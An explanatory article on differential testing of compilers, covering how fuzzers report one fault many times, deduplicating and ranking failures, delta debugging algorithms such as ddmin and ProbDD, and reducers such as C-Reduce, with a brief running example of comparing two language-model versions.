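# Reducing, deduplicating and ranking the disagreements found by differential testing

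## What is differential testing, and why does it report the same fault many times?

Differential testing finds errors in software by running the same input through two or more systems that ought to behave alike and reporting every input on which they differ. Much of its history involves compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Several independent compilers exist for a language such as C, and a C program should mean the same thing under all of them. William McKeeman named the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after some years of testing compilers at the computer manufacturer DIGITAL.

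Differential testing gets round a difficulty common to all software testing, which is telling correct behaviour from incorrect. Testers call whatever makes that judgement an *oracle*, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls the difficulty the "test oracle problem". An engineer who writes a test by hand can usually work out the expected answer. A *fuzzer*, a program that generates large numbers of random test inputs, can produce a million programs for testing a compiler, and nobody knows what any of them should print. Crashes are easy to judge ("a crash is never the right answer", as McKeeman put it). For the rest, he compared the outputs of several compilers, since a compiler whose output differs from the others' may have a bug. This replaces human effort with computer time, and because the machine can run millions of tests, even a tiny rate of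 differences yields a steady stream of bugs.

### Two compilers and one small program

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) includes a short function that two versions of the same compiler handled differently. The function stores 1 in a signed eight-bit variable `x` and 255 in an unsigned eight-bit variable `y`, then returns the result of `x > y`. C converts both values to ordinary integers before comparing them, so the function must return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255. The base version of GCC, a widely used open-source C compiler, handled this correctly, but the heavily patched version shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1 at every optimisation level. The patched version may have treated `y` as signed, in which case its eight bits would represent −1, and 1 is greater than −1. A tester who compiles the function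 with both versions and runs the results sees 0 from one and 1 from the other, which is a disagreement.

When only two compilers are compared, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. With three or more, the tester can take a vote. Yang and colleagues, who built the C fuzzer Csmith at the University of Utah, never saw a majority of compilers, or even two unrelated compilers, produce the same wrong output.

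The vote depends on the compilers being deterministic implementations of the same specification, and on the test program having a single meaning under that specification. C compilers meet the first condition, but a C program may not meet the second. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among options. Two correct compilers can differ on a program that contains either. McKeeman filtered out these false alarms after running the tests. He regenerated each differing test with checks around its arithmetic and discarded it if a check failed. Csmith avoids them while it generates the program, and most of its complexity serves that purpose.

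### One fault, many failures

A disagreement is a symptom, and *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) uses testers' usual terms to separate symptoms from their causes. A *fault*, or bug, is a flaw in the compiler's implementation. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that a test triggers, here either a compiler crash or a compiled program that doesn't do what its source code means (a "wrong-code" failure). Testing shows only failures, so someone has to infer the faults from them.

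Another GCC bug that Yang's group found shows why there can be many more failing programs than faults. When a C program passes an unsigned eight-bit value to a function that takes an ordinary integer, the function should receive a number from 0 to 255. One version of GCC converted the value as if it were signed when it replaced the call with a copy of the function's body to save time, so arguments from 128 to 255 arrived as negative numbers. This one mistake could make any program containing such a call fail, and two failing programs might have nothing in common that a reader would notice. Csmith found the most distinct crash errors with programs that averaged 81 KB. Programs that long can contain many constructs, so a common trigger will appear in many of them. A single test can also trigger more than one fault, though this is rare. Thirteen of the crashing tests that Chen's group collected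 triggered two.

A single fault can cause many tests to fail. Chen and colleagues ran Csmith against GCC 4.3.0 for a few days and got 3,799 failing tests, which they traced to 46 bugs. A second fuzzer, run against SpiderMonkey 1.6, Firefox's JavaScript engine, produced 2,603 failing tests from 28 bugs. They chose old releases because developers had since fixed most of the bugs, and the fixes helped show which bug caused each failure. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a recent release, GCC 13.1.0, to several older collections. Two weeks of fuzzing produced 42 programs that GCC miscompiled because of just 7 bugs.

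| System under test | Failing tests | Distinct faults | Tests per fault | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 4.3.0, crashes | 2,501 | 11 | 227 | Chen and colleagues |
| GCC 4.3.0, wrong code | 1,298 | 35 | 37 | Chen and colleagues |
| SpiderMonkey 1.6, all failures | 2,603 | 28 | 93 | Chen and colleagues |
| GCC 4.4.0, wrong code | 647 | 11 | 59 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GCC 13.1.0, wrong code | 42 | 7 | 6 | Zhou and colleagues |

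The problem is far milder in the last row, where a person could sort the 42 programs by hand. So its size depends on how buggy the system is and how long the fuzzer runs. Newer fuzzers still produce duplicates. *FunFuzz* (2026) uses a language model to write the test programs, but many of them may trigger the same defect with small variations in syntax, and the paper counts bugs only after removing duplicates.

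Failures are spread very unevenly over the faults, so averages hide most of the problem. In the 2013 study, some bugs turned up thousands of times more often than others. John Regehr, a co-author of that study, writes in his post about it, *Fuzzers Need Taming*, that a handful of failures picked at random will probably all come from the same bug or the same few bugs, while even a long run will contain some bugs that the fuzzer hit only once. If only one of 2,501 crashing tests triggers a given fault, a person who reads 15 of those tests at random has a 15 in 2,501 chance, about 0.6 per cent, of seeing it.

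Measurements on the real collections support this. After the SpiderMonkey tests had been shrunk and exact copies removed, a developer who read 15 of them at random would see about five of the 28 bugs. For GCC's wrong-code failures, 1,275 tests remained after shrinking, and a developer reading them in random order would have to read 1,204 on average to see all 35 bugs.

A bug's frequency is also a poor guide to its importance. It reflects how often the fuzzer generates code that triggers the bug, so a different fuzzer, or the same one with other settings, would give different counts. Yang's group noted that they could make a compiler's crash rate arbitrarily high by steering Csmith towards code that triggers known bugs. They ran a million programs through successive releases of GCC and of LLVM, another major compiler. For wrong-code errors, they could report only a rate for each release, not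 the number of bugs behind it, because they had no automatic way to map failing tests to bugs.

### Why some users gave up

The simplest way to deal with duplicates is to fix the first bug, run the fuzzer again and see what remains. Regehr thinks this works well for small projects but is hopeless for large ones. In November 2012, GCC's bug database held 2,403 open bugs of normal or higher severity, with a median age of about two years. A fuzzer that hits even some of those will report them every night. McKeeman had noticed the same problem at DIGITAL, where a bug would be "found again and again until it is fixed".

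Chen and colleagues describe the usual routine as starting the fuzzer, going to bed, and sifting through the new failures in the morning. They knew of several industrial compiler developers who stopped using Csmith because the sifting was no longer worth the effort, although the tool was still finding bugs. Regehr says these users kept getting bugs that were already known and that nobody was going to fix soon. This evidence is anecdotal, since the researchers give no names or count, and they were offering a remedy for the problem. But they were also reporting a failure of their own fuzzer, and McKeeman had described the same complaint fifteen years earlier. He quotes developers telling him "Don't waste our time; we have plenty of real errors to fix", and concludes that such testing is pointless if the developers cannot or will not use the results.

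The complaint reflects a difference in effort between finding bugs and handling reports. Yang's group put the cost of finding each of their more than 325 bugs at under $1,000, including salaries and machines, and the cost of finding one more at much less. Regehr argues in *Responsible and Effective Bugfinding* that each report usually takes a project's developers far more effort than finding the bug took, and that a tester who floods their tracker with obscure cases may permanently lose their trust. The developers may then not read the tester's next batch of reports, even if it includes a serious bug.

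### From raw reports to a reviewed list

Between the fuzzer's output and a list that developers will read lie four jobs: reducing, grouping, ranking and reviewing.

A *reducer* is a tool that shrinks a failing input while keeping the failure. It deletes or simplifies a piece, runs the test again, and undoes the change if the failure has gone. McKeeman's reducer had 23 kinds of change, including removing a statement and replacing a constant with 1. It typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few, which often took 10,000 or more compilations. A developer can see what is wrong in a few lines of C, but will rightly ignore a bug report that consists of a large random program. Small tests also help the later steps, since irrelevant code makes failures harder to compare.

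Grouping, which testers call *deduplication*, means deciding which failures stem from the same fault, so that each fault is reported once. This is trivial if every bug trips its own internal check and prints its own message, because testers can sort the failures by message. Wrong-code failures are the hard case because they print nothing. In *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration*, Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson (2025) describe a current industrial system they built with Amazon's developers of the Dafny programming language. The system briefly fuzzes each proposed change to the Dafny compiler and compares every failure with a database of known bugs, to keep duplicates out of the project's bug tracker.

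Ranking is needed because people stop reading before the end of the list. Regehr expects a person to inspect perhaps 10 or 15 tests, and certainly not 500. A good ranking puts tests for different faults at the top and tests for known, unwanted bugs at the bottom, so that someone who stops early has still seen most of the faults. Chen and colleagues ranked tests by how different they were from one another.

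A person still has to decide whether a failure is a real fault, whether it is new, and whether it is worth a developer's time. At DIGITAL, the person managing the tests did this by hand, discarding uninteresting and duplicate tests and entering the rest in the team's queue. Better tools reduce this work, but Regehr doubts they can ever eliminate it, because what counts as "distinct bugs" is ultimately a human construct.

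The order of these jobs can vary. Reducing a single Csmith program can take hours, so Zhou and colleagues group failures first and propose reducing only the few that someone will report. The Dafny system also checks for duplicates before reducing anything.

### Two versions of one system

The compared systems can be two versions of the same program. McKeeman suggested running an old compiler against its replacement and flagging every new result that disagrees with the old one, "correct or not", since customers may depend on the old behaviour. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe the practice at Google as running one input through two versions of a system. Used this way, differential testing detects changes in behaviour, and a person must then judge whether they are welcome.

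Researchers now compare language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt, in a similar way. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots. Another language model notes how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar notes, and each group becomes one sentence about how the models differ. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers at a time and writes down a difference it finds, which a statistical test on new prompts then confirms or rejects.

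The running example from here on is a developer who has one version of a language model in service and a new version ready to replace it. Both versions answer several thousand prompts, and many of their answers differ, some only because a model seldom gives the same answer twice. The two versions share no written specification, so there are no standard answers to check against, and a vote among other models would not settle which behaviour the developer should want. A few of the differences may matter for safety, such as a kind of dangerous request that the old version refused and the new one fulfils, and one reviewer has an afternoon to find them.

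## How does delta debugging shrink a failing input?

McKeeman's reducer relied on a list of changes that make sense in C programs, so a tester with another kind of input would need another list. Delta debugging needs no knowledge of the input's format. It treats the input as a sequence of elements, which may be characters, lines or recorded mouse clicks, and finds out by experiment which of them it can delete. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents the standard version, an algorithm called *ddmin*. Most reducers that compiler testers use today contain it or a close variant.

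### Pass, fail and unresolved

The tester supplies a check that runs a candidate input and returns one of three outcomes. The outcome is *fail* if the candidate triggers the failure under investigation, *pass* if it runs properly without triggering that failure, and *unresolved* if the run shows neither, for example because the candidate is half a C program and the compiler rejects it with a syntax error. ddmin keeps a smaller candidate only if the outcome is *fail*. It treats the other two outcomes alike and puts the deleted elements back. Many later tools therefore use a yes-or-no check, which their users call an *interestingness test*.

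In differential testing, the check can be whether two systems still disagree. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a ddmin-style reducer for each of 20 programming tasks. Each reducer shrank an input for as long as a faulty program and a correct one gave different outputs. One reducer cut an input of more than 3 MB to three lines. Across 200 faulty programs, 95 per cent of the reducers shrank the input within a minute, by 89.1 per cent on average.

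### The algorithm

ddmin starts with a failing input *c* and a number of parts, *n*, equal to 2.

1. Split *c* into *n* parts of roughly equal size.
2. Test each part on its own. If one fails, keep only that part, set *n* back to 2 and return to step 1.
3. If no part fails, test each complement, meaning *c* with one part removed. If a complement fails, keep it, lower *n* by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
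4. If no complement fails either and some part has more than one element, double *n*, up to the number of elements in *c*, and return to step 1.
5. Otherwise stop and return *c*.

Step 2 can remove half the input or more with one test, but a small fragment is unlikely to fail. A complement is closer to the original input, so it is more likely to fail, but keeping it removes less. Lowering *n* by one after a successful step 3 keeps the parts the same size, so ddmin continues deleting pieces of that size instead of starting again with halves.

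ddmin returns a *1-minimal* set of elements *c*, meaning that test(*c*) = fail and test(*c* − {*e*}) ≠ fail for every element *e* in *c*. The result is 1-minimal because ddmin stops only when every part is a single element and no complement fails, and each complement is then *c* with one element removed.

A 1-minimal input is not always the smallest one that fails. An unneeded pair of braces can survive in a C program because the compiler rejects the program if either brace is missing, although deleting both would preserve the failure. The smallest failing subset is called the *global minimum*, and finding it from test outcomes alone may require trying every subset. Eight elements have 256 subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. If *k* elements remain after reduction, confirming that no smaller subset fails takes 2^k − 2 tests, while confirming 1-minimality takes *k*.

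### A worked example

Suppose an input has eight elements, and that it fails whenever elements 3 and 6 are both present and passes otherwise. ddmin then runs these tests:

| Test | Elements kept | Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | pass | |
| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | pass | Neither half fails; split into four parts |
| 3 | 1 2 | pass | |
| 4 | 3 4 | pass | |
| 5 | 5 6 | pass | |
| 6 | 7 8 | pass | No part fails; try complements |
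| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | fail | Delete 1 and 2; three parts remain |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | pass | |
| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | fail | Delete 7 and 8; split into single elements |
| 10 | 3 | pass | |
| 11 | 4 | pass | |
| 12 | 5 | pass | |
| 13 | 6 | pass | No element fails alone; try complements |
| 14 | 4 5 6 | pass | |
| 15 | 3 5 6 | fail | Delete 4 |
| 16 | 3 6 | fail | Delete 5 |

After test 16 only {3, 6} remains. Tests 10 and 13 have already shown that 3 alone and 6 alone pass, so ddmin stops.

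The table leaves out 12 tests that repeat earlier ones. For example, the three parts after test 7 are {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, which ddmin already tried in tests 4 to 6. A sensible implementation avoids these repeats by storing past outcomes. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) traces ddmin on an eight-line C program that prints 10 instead of 7. The failure needs the first and last lines, and that trace also has 28 tests, 12 of them repeats.

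### How many tests it takes

In the worst case, ddmin takes *m*² + 3*m* tests to shrink an input of *m* elements. Zeller derives this in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a manuscript version of the 2002 paper, by dividing the run into two phases. In the first, every test is unresolved until each part is a single element. The number of parts doubles each time, so this phase takes at most 4*m* tests. In the second, the only complement that fails is always the last one ddmin tries, so it removes one element per round. A round with *k* parts takes 2*k* tests, and the rounds add up to *m*² − *m* tests.

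In the best case, one element causes the failure and every input containing it fails. One of the two halves then always fails, so ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ *m* tests. With eight elements, ddmin needs at most 6 tests in the best case and 88 in the worst; the example took 16.

On real inputs, ddmin usually starts near its best case and ends much closer to its worst. Zeller reduced a 755-character C program that crashed GCC. The first two tests brought it down to 188 characters, because the crash came from a single function. Reaching the final 77 characters took another 731 tests, many of them on programs with broken syntax. The work took only 34 seconds because each test was fast. The last stretch can take far more tests. Zeller also fed a million random characters to FLEX, a Unix tool that generates text scanners, and it crashed. ddmin cut the input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then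 needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. Most of those tests only showed that nothing else could be removed, which a tester may not need to know. One remedy Zeller suggests is to stop at a time limit.

### The Mozilla case

In July 1999, the Mozilla web browser's bug database held more than 370 open reports that nobody had simplified, and the project was recruiting volunteers to simplify them by hand. Zeller and Hildebrandt automated the simplification of a report from that database about a crash during printing.

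A recording of the reproduced crash captured all screen, keyboard and mouse events, 95 of which were user actions. ddmin replayed shorter and shorter versions of the recording. After 82 runs, which took 21 minutes, three actions remained: pressing Alt and P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The user's bug report had described setting two margins to 0.50, printing to a file, and then repeating both steps, but none of this was needed to trigger the crash.

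Next they reduced the web page, treating each of its 896 lines of HTML as an element. Another 57 runs left one line, `<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`, which creates a menu. The two reductions together took 139 runs and 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC. A final pass over the characters of that line left only `<SELECT>`, so the bug report could simply state that printing `<SELECT>` causes a crash.

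Reduction also helps with duplicates. Two people who hit the crash on different pages could have filed reports with hardly a line in common, yet both pages could shrink to the same tag. Zeller notes that a minimal test covers other reports that differ from it only in irrelevant details. But the original page contained several menus, and ddmin returned just one. If an input fails for two independent reasons, the reduced version keeps only one of them, and the tester learns about the other only by running the reducer again.

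### Isolating a difference instead

The 2002 paper also includes a more general algorithm, *dd*, which takes a passing input as well as a failing one. The passing input can be an empty file. ddmin only shrinks the failing input, whereas dd also enlarges the passing one, adding elements as long as it still passes, until the two inputs differ as little as possible.

In the eight-element example, dd can start by testing {1, 2, 3, 4}, which passes and becomes the new passing input. Next, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} fails and becomes the new failing input. Then {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} passes, so after three tests instead of 16, the two inputs differ only in element 6. If no test is unresolved, dd needs at most log₂ *m* tests and always narrows the difference to a single element. Unresolved outcomes slow it down because they change neither input.

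Using dd instead of ddmin can greatly reduce the number of tests. On the GCC crash, dd needed 59 tests and ddmin needed 731. The two programs dd ended with differed by two characters, and the one containing `i = i + j + 1` crashed the compiler while the one containing `i + j + 1` did not. When Zeller reran the FLEX experiments with a stricter check that also compared where the program crashed, ddmin took between 34,450 and 37,454 tests per input, and dd took between 23 and 51.

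However, dd's output is harder to use than ddmin's. Element 3 also matters in the example, but dd identifies only element 6 because 3 is in both inputs. For FLEX, the two inputs differed by one character but shared about 7,800, all of which the programmer has to keep in mind. ddmin's small, self-contained input suits bug reports better.

### Trees and probabilities

ddmin wastes many tests on programs because it ignores their structure. Cutting a C program at arbitrary characters mostly produces text that no compiler accepts. *Hierarchical delta debugging* (HDD), by Misherghi and Su, first parses the input into a tree, whose top level might hold a program's functions and declarations, with statements below them and expressions below those. As *Extending Hierarchical Delta Debugging with Hoisting* (2021) explains, HDD runs ddmin on one level at a time, from the root towards the leaves, and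 deleting a node deletes everything beneath it. An unneeded function of 200 lines can go in one test. If the tool repeats the whole pass until nothing changes, the result is *1-tree-minimal*, meaning that no single node can go without losing the failure. Perses, a later tool, also uses the language's grammar so that every candidate it tries is syntactically valid.

*Probabilistic delta debugging* (ProbDD) changes how the search picks what to delete. It gives every element the same starting probability *p* of being needed, such as 0.25, and then tries deleting the block of *s* elements with the highest expected saving, *s* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. At 0.25, blocks of three and four tie for the best score. If the input still fails without the block, the deletion is permanent. If not, ProbDD raises the probability of each element in the block, dividing by 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*, and tries other elements before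 returning to these.

On the eight-element example with blocks of four, ProbDD tries to delete {1, 2, 3, 4} and then {5, 6, 7, 8}, and neither deletion works. All the probabilities are now about 0.37, which makes pairs the best size. ProbDD tries the pairs in order and removes {1, 2} and {7, 8}. The probabilities of the remaining four elements have reached 0.61, so ProbDD tries them one at a time and removes 4 and 5. The whole run takes ten tests.

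*Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared ProbDD with ddmin on 76 inputs: C programs that trigger compiler bugs, XML files that crash a database, and command-line utilities with code to strip out. ProbDD took 27 per cent less time and ran 52 per cent fewer tests, and the sizes of the results did not differ significantly. On the 20 C programs, ddmin ran 901,128 tests. In 490,896 of them it kept one small part and deleted the rest, which worked only nine times. In another 170,884 it tried again to delete a part it had already failed to delete, which worked 222 times. Together, these two kinds of attempt made up almost three-quarters of the tests. In the worked example, too, ten of the 16 tests tried a part on its own, and none reproduced the failure.

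ProbDD skips both kinds of test, so its result is occasionally not 1-minimal. This happened in 76 of 6,871 runs on the C programs, or about 1 per cent. Repeating the reduction until nothing changes mostly fixes this.

ProbDD's probabilities reflect little more than how many rounds each element has survived. Zhang's group worked out that the best block size *s* is about −1/ln(1 − *p*), which makes (1 − *p*)^*s* about 1/*e*. Each unsuccessful round therefore multiplies *p* by 1/(1 − 1/*e*), or about 1.58, whatever the input contains. When they replaced the probability with a simple counter, the tool performed just as well.

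ProbDD's gain also depends on the reducer it runs in. In *WDD*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran both algorithms inside HDD and inside Perses on 32 C programs, which averaged 77,723 tokens (the words and symbols of the code), and on 30 XML files. The table gives averages from their results.

| Inputs and reducer | Time with ddmin | Time with ProbDD | Tokens left, ddmin | Tokens left, ProbDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
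| C programs, HDD | 652 min | 101 min | 518 | 567 |
| C programs, Perses | 76 min | 58 min | 281 | 280 |
| XML files, HDD | 53 min | 50 min | 98 | 89 |
| XML files, Perses | 22 min | 31 min | 38 | 37 |

On the C programs, switching from HDD to Perses while keeping ddmin saves more time than replacing ddmin does, and it nearly halves the size of the result. On XML files, Perses is slower with ProbDD than with ddmin. Part of ProbDD's large lead in the first row probably depends on the quality of the ddmin implementation. Both studies include a program that triggers LLVM bug 27137. On that program, ProbDD inside HDD took about 20,000 seconds in one study and 22,000 in the other, but ddmin took 207,000 seconds in one and 64,000 in the other. Neither study ran ddmin on a program's plain text, so their results don't measure how much the tree itself saves.

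ddmin splits a list into parts with equal numbers of nodes, but one node may be a short declaration and the next a long function. In one case the largest part had 8,752 tokens and the smallest had 5. Zhou's group proposed splitting by token count instead, which cut HDD's time by 51 per cent and made its results 9 per cent smaller. It cut Perses's time by only 7 per cent, because Perses relies less on ddmin.

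### What the search assumes

Tao and Xue list three assumptions behind delta debugging. An input is *monotone* if adding elements to a failing subset never makes the failure disappear. It is *unambiguous* if, whenever two subsets fail, the elements they share also fail. It is *consistent* if every test gives a definite answer. When all three hold, as in the worked example, exactly one smallest set of elements causes the failure, and any 1-minimal result is that set.

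Real inputs are often ambiguous or not monotone. The Mozilla page was ambiguous because it had several menus. Zeller gives a non-monotone example, a program that fails on any HTML tag without a closing tag. Given `<A></A><B>`, delta debugging may return `<A>`, although the unclosed tag in the original input was `<B>`. ddmin still returns a 1-minimal input, but that input may trigger the failure in a different way from the original. Reduction can also switch from one fault to another, which testers call slippage.

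Monotonicity also makes some tests unnecessary, because every subset of a passing input should pass too. Eight of the 16 tests in the worked example could be skipped for this reason. Since monotonicity sometimes fails, Tao and Xue's method keeps a running estimate of how well it has held and skips such tests with a matching probability. The method took 59.2 per cent less time than CHISEL, a reducer that uses a ddmin-style search, and produced results 6.7 per cent smaller. It took 22.0 per cent less time than ProbDD.

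Consistency is the hardest to do without, because ddmin decides whether to keep each deletion after a single run. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted delta debugging to a lift controller and a mobile robot whose simulated tests can pass on one run and fail on the next. They run each candidate several times and compare the outcomes statistically with those of the original input. Repeating every candidate made the search prohibitively slow, so their faster versions try deletions speculatively and repeat the checks only when necessary. Shrinking a prompt to a language model needs the same kind of repeated test, because the model's answers also vary from run to run.

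## What do C-Reduce and later reducers add, and how can reduction mislead?

ddmin and its relatives shrink an input only by deleting parts of it. On C programs this causes two problems. The search often stops while the program is still thousands of bytes long, and many of the programs it produces are no longer valid tests, so a disagreement over them doesn't show a compiler bug. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, built a reducer called C-Reduce to deal with both. They compared it with Berkeley delta, the tool that compiler developers most commonly used at the time, which runs a variant of ddmin over the lines of a file. A helper program first puts each function on a single line, so that one deletion can remove it, and later spreads the code over more lines to allow finer cuts.

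### Why deletion gets stuck

Suppose a failing program calls a function `f(int a, int b)` in 20 places, and `f` never uses `b`. Deleting `b` from the definition breaks all 20 calls, and deleting the second argument from one call breaks that call. The compiler rejects the program either way, so a reducer that removes one piece at a time can't remove `b`.

ddmin also never accepts a larger program, although the route to a much smaller one may pass through it. Copying a function's body into the place that calls it can make the program longer for a while, but the function itself can then go.

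Regehr reported around 500 compiler bugs, and he recalls in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that reducing the programs slowed the reporting. Berkeley delta often left programs orders of magnitude larger than those he could produce by hand.

### When the reduced program proves nothing

Consider a C program that declares an integer `x`, sets it to 2 and returns `x + 1`. Compiler A correctly compiles it to return 3, but a bug in compiler B makes it return something else. A reducer that checks only whether the two disagree may delete the line `x = 2`. The program then reads `x` before it has a value, which is undefined behaviour, so the C standard allows any result. GCC and Clang return different results for this program on a common Linux platform, even with optimisation switched off. The reducer therefore accepts the program, although it is no longer evidence of a bug in B. Regehr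 and colleagues found that a search that goes wrong in this way is likely to stay wrong, because every later candidate builds on the invalid program.

To measure how often reduced programs execute undefined behaviour, the researchers reduced 41 miscompiled programs, screening each candidate with compiler warnings, a static analyser and the memory-error detector Valgrind. Even so, 12 of the 41 final programs (29 per cent) executed undefined behaviour. The researchers believed that even a lower rate of invalid reports would lead a compiler team to start ignoring the sender.

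To keep reduction from introducing undefined behaviour, C-Reduce can be run with a tool that detects it directly. The experiments used two such tools, KCC, an interpreter generated from a formal definition of C, and Frama-C, an analysis framework. Reduction takes longer with either tool, especially KCC. C-Reduce's median time on the 41 programs was 7 minutes with Frama-C and 72 minutes with KCC, and one program for Intel's compiler took 81 minutes with Frama-C and over 38 hours with KCC. The two tools sometimes disagreed about whether a program was valid, and in a few cases the C standard was so unclear that experts couldn't settle the question. Programs that crash the compiler can usually skip this check, because a vendor will normally fix a crash even if the program that causes it is invalid.

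### C-Reduce's loop of passes

C-Reduce separates the search from the edits. Each kind of edit is a *pass*, a small program that goes through the file and makes one change at a time. The core of the tool works as follows:

1. Copy the current program and let the first pass make one change to the copy.
2. Run the interestingness test on the copy. If the copy is interesting, it becomes the current program. If not, discard it and move the pass on to its next opportunity.
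3. Repeat until the pass has no opportunities left, then go on to the next pass.
4. After the last pass, start again from the first if the file has become smaller during this round. Otherwise stop.

Step 4 guarantees that the process ends, as long as each pass ends, because a file can shrink only a limited number of times. A single change may still make the file longer, and several passes lengthen it so that other passes can make progress.

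The 2012 version of C-Reduce had more than 50 passes, and a later one had 110. Some make tiny edits, such as replacing a number with 0 or 1, or `a+b` with `a`. One removes runs of lines, as Berkeley delta does. Others resemble compiler transformations, such as inlining small functions or breaking a structure into separate variables. One of these removes a parameter from a function and the matching argument from every call at once, which solves the problem with `b`. It also declares `b` as a local variable in case the function body uses it, and a later pass deletes the variable if it is unused.

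C-Reduce first runs the passes that can remove whole functions. Otherwise, Regehr writes, it could spend days or weeks shrinking numbers in a huge file. C-Reduce also aims for clarity, since a person has to read the result. One pass turns a C union, whose members share the same memory, into an ordinary structure. This lengthens the program by a byte or more but makes it considerably easier to understand.

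### The 2012 comparison

The researchers collected 98 failing programs from Csmith, 57 that crashed a compiler and 41 that a compiler translated wrongly. They ran Berkeley delta and three reducers of their own on each. Seq-Reduce randomly alters the choices Csmith made when generating the program, and Fast-Reduce uses information from running the program to decide what to cut. Both work only on Csmith's programs, whereas C-Reduce accepts any C program. The table shows averages. For the wrongly translated programs, the Berkeley delta and C-Reduce figures come from runs that used Frama-C to check validity.

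| Reducer | Wrong code: bytes left | Wrong code: minutes | Crashes: bytes left | Crashes: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | 58,208 | | 108,608 | |
| Berkeley delta | 7,256 | 4 | 10,407 | 4 |
| Seq-Reduce | 14,462 | 20 | 29,519 | 20 |
| Fast-Reduce | 15,470 | 1 | 52,184 | 2 |
| C-Reduce | 258 | 12 | 151 | 4 |

C-Reduce's outputs were on average more than 25 times smaller than those of the other reducers, and it was the only one whose outputs the researchers would regularly paste straight into a bug report. Its median-sized output for a wrong-code bug was a 192-byte program, reduced from 94 KB. The program copies a structure with three fields, assigns the copy to itself and prints the third field. GCC 4.3.0 miscompiles it at one optimisation level.

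The 25-fold figure depends on Berkeley delta being the strongest rival in the test. Regehr's group couldn't obtain the C version of HDD, the tree-based method, so they compared C-Reduce with published HDD results for three programs that crashed an old GCC. C-Reduce left 41, 20 and 42 tokens, and HDD left 51, 19 and 58. Three programs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that much of the gap in the table comes from Berkeley delta's line-based cuts.

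Some failures are hard for any reducer to shrink. A bug in the code that handles a shortage of processor registers may need a large program to create the shortage. Intermittent failures also cause trouble, so the researchers turned off Linux's randomization of memory addresses, a security feature that made some compiler bugs appear in only some runs.

### Grammars, random choices and language models

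C-Reduce's compiler-like passes take a lot of work to build and apply only to C and C++. *LPR* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that inlining functions took 604 lines of C++ in one version. Later reducers try to get small, valid results with less work for each language.

Perses needs only a language's grammar. It rewrites the grammar so that the removable parts of a program appear in three forms, which *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction* (2024) lists as zero or more items, one or more items, and an optional item. The form determines what Perses may delete. It can empty a list of zero or more statements, must leave one item in a list of one or more, and can drop an optional `else` branch. A candidate that parses may still not compile. If Perses deletes a variable's declaration while another line uses the variable, the compiler rejects the program and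 Perses has to undo the deletion.

*DRReduce* (2026) traces this kind of failure to references between distant parts of a program. The tool maps those references, repairs them when it deletes something, and then leaves the finer cuts to a grammar-guided reducer. On C and Java programs, its results were on average 51.9 per cent smaller than those of Perses, but only 14.9 per cent smaller than those of WDD, the method that splits lists by token count. *Scythe* (2026) also removes whole declarations before a tree-based reducer starts. The paper says that language-specific tools such as C-Reduce produce smaller results but work in only one language. Regehr partly disputes the one-language limit, since C-Reduce usually does a credible job on other languages too.

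Hypothesis, a testing library for Python, avoids invalid results by shrinking the random choices that produced an input rather than the input itself. Suppose a generator builds a list of numbers by repeatedly choosing 1 to add a number or 0 to stop, and the program under test fails on any number above 255. The choices 1, 7, 1, 300, 1, 4, 0 produce the list [7, 300, 4]. Deleting the pair 1, 7 and running the generator again gives [300, 4], and deleting 1, 4 gives [300]. Hypothesis then tries smaller values until the choices are 1, 256, 0 and the list is [256]. It always prefers a shorter sequence of choices, and between two of equal length it prefers the one with the smaller value at the first place where they differ.

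Hypothesis's reducer produces only inputs that its generator could have made. Its creator, MacIver, points out in *Notes on Test-Case Reduction* that reduction can therefore lead to an invalid input only if the generator could already have made one. spirv-fuzz, which tests compilers for graphics code, similarly shrinks the list of small changes by which it built a test. But these reducers need a record of how the input was made, so they can't shrink a file that a user sends in.

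Validity also doesn't guarantee a small result. Seq-Reduce applied the same idea to Csmith, and its programs were all valid but about twice the size of Berkeley delta's. Changing an early choice altered everything Csmith generated afterwards, which often removed the code that triggered the bug.

Reducers that use a language model aim to make compiler-like edits, as C-Reduce does, without separate code for each one. According to Zhang and colleagues, LPR was the first such reducer. LPR first uses Perses to cut the program to a size the model can handle. It then asks the model to make changes, such as listing the loops and unrolling each one, and runs Perses again on the result. In one test for an LLVM bug, the model unrolled three nested loops into hundreds of lines, and Perses deleted all but one. C-Reduce kept the loops because it had no pass for unrolling them.

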